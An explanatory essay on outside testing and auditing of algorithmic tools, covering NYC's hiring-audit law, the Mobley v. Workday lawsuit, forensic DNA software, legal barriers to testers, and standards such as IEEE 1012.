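A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact, meaning a markedly worse effect on one protected group, intended or not. The tool would have had to select 24 women to reach 0.80. Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. If the tool were equally likely to select a man or a woman, a gap this large would appear about 5 percent of the time.

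The ratio does not measure accuracy. Suppose that 30 of the men and 18 of the women would have done the job well. A tool that picked exactly those people would make no mistakes and still score 0.60. If 30 of the women would also have done well, the same result would mean that the tool turned away 12 capable women and no capable men. A tool that picked people at random would be useless but score close to 1.00. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed.

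Missing data can also hide a failing ratio. Suppose the tool had selected 25 of the 100 women, for a ratio of 0.83, which passes. If another 20 rejected applicants, all women, had left the question about sex blank, the true ratio would be 0.69.

### Required audits in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to publish these ratios. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability, and it does not test whether the tool picks good workers.

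Few employers have posted audits or notices. In a study described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. Of the 267 employers with open jobs within the city's jurisdiction, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score less than the interview need not audit the tool, and outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true.

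The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective." The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DiNapoli's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 line, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of his recommendations, including asking for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

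Enforcement had depended on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that AI is screening them. DiNapoli noted in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that applicants are often unaware of the screening.

The law is also a poor test of what Matthews wants. The employer picks the auditor, who gains nothing by finding faults. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. So the weak results count against this kind of audit more than against adversarial testing.

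### Testing through a lawsuit

Plaintiffs' lawyers do have a motive to find faults, and *Mobley v. Workday* is one example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, and plaintiffs say some rejections came within hours. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue.

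In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at that stage is low. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that permits disparate impact claims under the federal age law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

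Getting evidence has been harder. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, the two things an outside tester would want most. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that she held that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also held that Workday did not control the applicant data. Under Workday's contract, quoted in CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the customer owns that data. The plaintiffs have subpoenaed outside companies, some of which replied that Workday should supply the data. Beeler did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it prepares for the government, because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants.

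A Workday spokesperson said in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that the company's rigorous testing confirms that its tools "do not harm protected groups." Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to reveal the tests just because it had mentioned them outside the lawsuit. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put their bias testing under legal counsel to keep it privileged. The ruling gives every vendor a reason to keep its test results private, as one would expect from Matthews's argument, although some companies might not test at all if plaintiffs could read the results.

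On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify the broader class action and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence whether employers had switched on a disputed feature, as 112 had, or had not, as was the case for nearly 500.

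That last argument is a good reason not to rely on anecdotes. Applicants made more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications, so most people get rejected whatever the software does. The argument also suggests a useful comparison between how older and younger applicants fared at employers with the feature on and at employers with it off. The plaintiffs would need applicants' ages and outcomes, and after more than three years of litigation they do not have the ages. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

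Courts sometimes order more disclosure. Ignacio Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving the hospital. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials and records of its AI review board. According to the lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the overall error rate could be well below 90 percent, but with so few appeals the company had little pressure to find out what it was.

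### The gaming objection

Some vendors say that disclosure would let people manipulate their systems. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, replies that this is a real danger only if people can easily change how they score on the criteria, and if doing so doesn't make them more deserving. Someone who starts paying on time after learning that a lender looks at years of payment history, for example, has become a better borrower.

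His reply works well for most of Matthews's cases, because a suspect cannot change his DNA or a defendant his past convictions. It works less well for gunshot detection, where a map of the microphones would help a shooter avoid them, and worst for hiring. One of the disputed Workday features compares a résumé with the job posting. An applicant who knew how it scored the match could paste in the right phrases within minutes without becoming any better at the job.

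For sensitive cases, Cofone proposes disclosing different things to different people. The public could see how many people a system approves or rejects in each group, and auditors could read the code under a confidentiality agreement. This removes most of the risk, and the protective orders in the DNA cases worked much the same way. But he also wants companies to disclose how a system's errors differ between groups, and an employer cannot calculate that for applicants it never hired.

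Matthews's own proposals have this problem too. She wants developers to provide "clear, scriptable interfaces" so that outsiders can test their systems automatically. A researcher could use one to submit thousands of résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent age, but a company that sells résumé advice could use it to learn which phrases raise the score. Limiting access to approved testers would prevent much of this, but whoever approves them could turn away the most hostile ones.

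## Rules that would require and protect testing

Matthews and her co-authors have proposed several ways to make outside testing routine, so that testers would not have to rely on a vendor's goodwill or a judge's order. Most of the proposals are meant to give testers access to the software, create incentives for testing, or protect testers from lawsuits.

### Purchasing rules

Public agencies buy a lot of high-stakes software, and a vendor has the most reason to cooperate before the sale. In their 2020 paper, Matthews and colleagues therefore propose that agencies require openness from bidders, or at least give them substantial credit for it. A bidder could earn credit by opening its source code or by sharing its bug database, change log, internal test results and design documents. A change log would have been especially useful with FST, because it could have revealed in 2011 that the laboratory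 had altered the program after its approval.

They also want buyers to insist on an interface that lets a script run the program on many samples. Many DNA programs have no built-in way to do this. Researchers can modify an open program to run in batches, but this may introduce new faults, and they then have to validate their version.

Giving bidders points for openness may not change who wins. Suppose a state scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for openness. A vendor that discloses nothing can still beat a fully open rival by scoring 11 points more on price and features. A strict requirement avoids this, but if the main sellers all refuse, the laboratory has nothing to buy.

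The plan also depends on the buyer, and Matthews herself argues that buyers' interests differ from those of the people they use the software to judge. A laboratory that would rather not have its results questioned has little reason to reward openness. A legislature or a central purchasing office would probably have to impose the rule. Even then, the rule might not have covered FST, which the New York laboratory developed itself, and it would not cover private employers. IEEE's *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems* gives government buyers a process that runs from defining the problem to signing the contract, but that process is of little use if an agency doesn't want to ask hard questions.

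### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the faults they report. Matthews and colleagues would let either the developer or a third party fund it. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to providing the kind of tester Matthews has in mind, someone who gains by finding a fault.

The money may not be enough, though. A tester with a 5 percent chance of earning a $10,000 bounty can expect $500 on average, which would not pay for a week of reading code. Testing a DNA program also requires a working copy, mixtures with known contributors and some knowledge of forensic statistics. Paying testers for their time would probably work better than offering prizes, and the 2020 paper mentions "other funding streams," which could include such payments.

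Whoever pays the bounty also decides what counts as a fault. FST's hidden function did what its programmers intended, so if the laboratory had run the bounty, it would probably have rejected a claim from Adams, though someone else running a fund might have paid him.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader approach for general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form so that companies could reproduce them. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass reports to other affected companies, since several models may have the same flaw. This would make reporting easier, but each company would still write its own program's rules.

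### Comparing rival programs

Matthews and colleagues recommend that laboratories regularly run real cases through more than one DNA program. A disagreement would give a concrete reason to look for a fault, even if nobody had suspected one. It would not show which program was wrong, because nobody knows the true contributors in a real case. They also found in their own experiment that much of the disagreement may come from settings rather than errors.

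Agreement between programs can also mislead. Suppose two programs each wrongly include 1 in 1,000 people who did not contribute. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly include the same person only once in a million comparisons. If half of each program's errors come from a shared flaw, both will wrongly include the same person once in 2,000 comparisons, and comparing their results will reveal only the other half of each program's errors.

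The paper also recommends that NIST standardize parameters, file formats and the way programs define population frequencies. Common file formats would make comparing programs much easier. But if every program used the same frequency table, a mistake in the table would affect them all, and comparing them would not reveal it.

A less demanding proposal needs only one program. When an analyst is unsure of a setting, the court would hear how the result changes under other plausible values. A likelihood ratio that falls from 1,000 to 2 when the assumed drop-out rate changes slightly is poor evidence, whichever rate is correct.

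### The law on outside testing

Testers who have access may still worry about lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, the law professor Paul Ohm calls it the most important federal law against hacking and notes that it allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. If breaking a website's rules makes access unauthorized, a researcher who invents job applicants to test a hiring site could be committing a crime.

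The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A tester who gets around encryption to study a program may violate the act even without selling or sharing copies. Terms of service can ban testing or include a "DeWitt clause," which forbids customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. In her 2020 article, Matthews writes that the two laws have "a real and chilling impact on research." Researchers who could win in court may still decide that a study isn't worth the risk.

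In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered whether people violate the CFAA when they have permission to see information but look at it for an improper purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had accepted money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use.

ACM (2020) filed a brief supporting neither side, and Matthews is one of the 31 committee members listed on it. When a browser requests a page, the server sends a copy, so ACM argued that anyone who posts a page without a password has authorized the public to read it. The relevant part of the CFAA does not mention purpose, and courts are supposed to read criminal laws narrowly. ACM added that if breaking terms of service were a federal crime, companies could in effect write criminal law.

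To show what a broad reading would endanger, the brief lists 20 studies that collected web data automatically. One examined whether résumé search engines ranked 855,000 job candidates differently by gender. Another searched 11,000 shopping sites for designs that trick customers and found deceptive practices on 183 of them. Rieke, Duarte and colleagues also argued, in *Amicus brief on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, that testing for online discrimination often requires researchers to break a site's rules.

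ACM's argument covers only public information, and the police database in Van Buren's case was not public. It would protect someone who collects job advertisements, but not necessarily someone who tests a hiring tool behind a login page. ACM also accepted that a company could still sue for breach of contract.

In June 2021 the Court reversed Van Buren's conviction. The American Antitrust Institute's *Supreme Court Adopts Narrow Reading of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* explains that the Court rejected the government's broad interpretation. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. But the Court left open whether a contract can make something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

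Later decisions have helped testers unevenly. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA, but a trial judge then found that the company doing it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The same year, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop private lawsuits. IEEE-USA's *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still called for the government to clarify whether people may reverse engineer and evaluate proprietary AI. In 2024 the Copyright Office renewed a DMCA exemption for security research but recommended against one for research on bias in generative AI, largely because the main obstacles were account bans and terms of service rather than the DMCA.

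Matthews and colleagues would amend both laws to permit testing for disparate impact and other unfair practices, and would stop companies from using terms of service to forbid such tests or their publication. The second change now seems more important, since testers have gained the least protection against contract restrictions. But neither change would give anyone a copy of the software to test.

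### ACM's principles

ACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) set out seven principles: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. The last two matter most for Matthews's argument. Auditability meant recording models, algorithms, data and decisions so that people who suspected harm could audit them. Validation and testing meant rigorously checking models, documenting the results and routinely testing for discrimination. ACM only "encouraged" institutions to publish those results, according to the text in American Scientist (2017).

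An auditor can use records to reconstruct a single decision and tests to find a pattern across many decisions. But under these principles an institution could do all its own testing. New York's laboratory could have claimed to comply, since it ran a validation study on FST and documented it.

ACM's revised version, the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022), has nine principles. Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Matthews were its lead authors. The statement calls for mandatory independent verification and validation of systems with a critical impact on life and well-being. Developers should also help third parties test their systems, for example by providing interfaces and dropping contract terms that discourage publication.

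The 2022 version also has stricter rules on records. Organizations should keep enough to replicate a result as well as audit it, and should do so when someone alleges harm, not only when someone suspects it. They should also log the errors they find and fix. Both versions accept that trade secrets can justify giving access only to qualified people, but the 2022 version adds that secrecy should not limit third-party scrutiny or excuse developers from repairing errors.

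These changes bring ACM's position much closer to what Matthews had argued for. But the principles are still not binding, and they do not specify who counts as "qualified," which would let a vendor reject a hostile expert. They also list hiring among the areas that need more transparency, but do not specify whether its impact is "critical" enough to require independent checking.

### Grading risk with IEEE 1012

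In *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology* (2022), Matthews, Hedin and Canellas call for high-stakes systems to follow IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that has been used to check nuclear weapons systems and crewed spacecraft. The standard requires more rigorous checking when a failure would be worse or more likely.

The consequences of a failure can be negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic. Critical failures include permanent injury and "major financial or social loss." Catastrophic ones include death and "extensive financial or social loss." A system needs independent checking if catastrophic consequences could occur occasionally or critical ones will probably occur.

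If a tool scores résumés and rejects the lowest half before a recruiter reads them, missing out on one job might be a marginal loss, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the tool, it may reject the same person repeatedly, and the consequence is critical because months without work are a major financial loss.

The likelihood of harm depends on whether one counts errors per applicant or per year. Suppose the tool handles 10,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 2 percent of them. An error is unlikely for any one applicant, but there will be about 200 a year. The yearly count is the better measure because the standard grades systems rather than single decisions. By that measure, critical harm is probable and the tool needs independent checking. A vendor could reach the opposite conclusion by calling each rejection marginal and pointing to the 2 percent.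 Since a higher grade means more expensive checking, the vendor should not assign the grade.

Independence has three parts:

- **Technical:** The checkers did not help develop the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or test any they share.
- **Managerial:** A separate organization decides what to test and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval.
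- **Financial:** The developer does not control the budget, so it cannot cut off the money when the results look bad.

These conditions are stricter than those for most audits of hiring tools, but they mainly guard against pressure from the developer. Matthews and colleagues say that buyers and users may not do the independent checking themselves but may pay someone else to do it. A crime laboratory could therefore choose and pay the checkers of its own DNA software, although its interests are among those Matthews distrusts. Independent checkers also earn no more for finding a fault than for finding none. Matthews and colleagues tell them to look for reasons the system fails, which is good advice but gives them a weaker motive than a defense expert has.

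IEEE-USA has also asked government bodies to publish these reports. A similar rule for employers would prevent a repeat of *Mobley v. Workday*, in which the court let Workday keep its bias tests privileged.

### A template for regulating AI

In 2023 Matthews proposed IEEE 1012 as a model for AI regulation in *How Should We Regulate AI?*, a guide for IEEE-USA. IEEE-USA's summary of the guide applies the standard's approach to risk to the whole debate about AI, including concerns about disinformation and existential risk. In 2020 IEEE-USA had called for independent checking under IEEE 1012 before anyone deployed a high-risk system. In its formal position of November 2023, it cited Matthews's guide but asked for less than it had in 2020, calling for proper vetting and audits of a system's impact.

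Verification means checking a system against its requirements, and the proposal's main difficulty is that nobody writes down why a trained résumé screener should give one applicant a 71 and another a 64. Those scores depend on the training data, which, as Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2020, can matter more to a tester than the source code. A DNA program is easier to verify because a programmer can write down how it should combine its likelihood ratios, and a checker can see whether it does.

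Developers can set statistical requirements instead, such as wrongly rejecting fewer than 1 in 1,000 qualified applicants. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is

(1 − p)^n

To be 95 percent confident that a tool's error rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p tests without a single mistake, because a tool with an error rate of p would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 3,000 tests. The result holds only for applicants like those in the test, and only until the developer retrains the tool. The testers would also have to know which applicants were qualified.

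General-purpose models are even harder to test, because no test set can represent everything people will ask of them. In its *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), IEEE-USA recommended using IEEE 1012's levels to set tiers of risk, but also told NIST that general-purpose systems need their own kind of evaluation. This division is sensible because the rules on grading and independence depend on what people use a system for and who checks it, so they can apply to any system. The methods for checking against requirements suit narrow tools much better than general-purpose ones.

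### How much source code matters

Many scholars of algorithmic accountability share Matthews's distrust of black boxes but disagree about the remedy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats audits as one of several "standards of care," which give people a baseline for judging whether a system has gone wrong. IEEE 1012 could supply such a baseline. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) is closer to Matthews's own approach. It proposes a method for defense lawyers to test software on the kinds of evidence most relevant to their case.

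Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is not enough for accountability, because reading code does not always reveal how a program will behave or prove that an agency used that code in a particular case. They also argue that disclosure is unnecessary, because cryptography can prove some things about a program without revealing it. An agency could publish a kind of digital seal of its program before making any decisions, then later prove that each decision came from the sealed version while keeping the program secret.

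If the New York laboratory had sealed the version of FST that the state approved, results from the altered program would have failed the check, and defense lawyers would have known about the change in 2011. They would not have known whether the change was harmful, because a seal shows only whether a program has changed.

Matthews agrees that access to source code is not enough. She thinks publishing a flaw achieves little unless someone has to fix it. Her co-authored papers differ in emphasis on whether access is necessary. The 2020 paper stresses that people can audit software without its source. The 2022 paper with Hedin and Canellas holds that independent checking typically requires the source, because running test cases will not always trigger a fault. The DNA cases support both positions, since code review exposed FST's hidden function but none of STRmix's known coding errors.

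### Audits of advanced AI

The same questions about independence arise when outsiders audit companies that build advanced AI models. If a company hires its own auditor, the audit's independence depends largely on whether the auditor can choose what to examine and report the findings without the company's approval. Access also matters, because someone who reads only the company's public safety report could get too favorable a view if the report omits unfavorable evidence.
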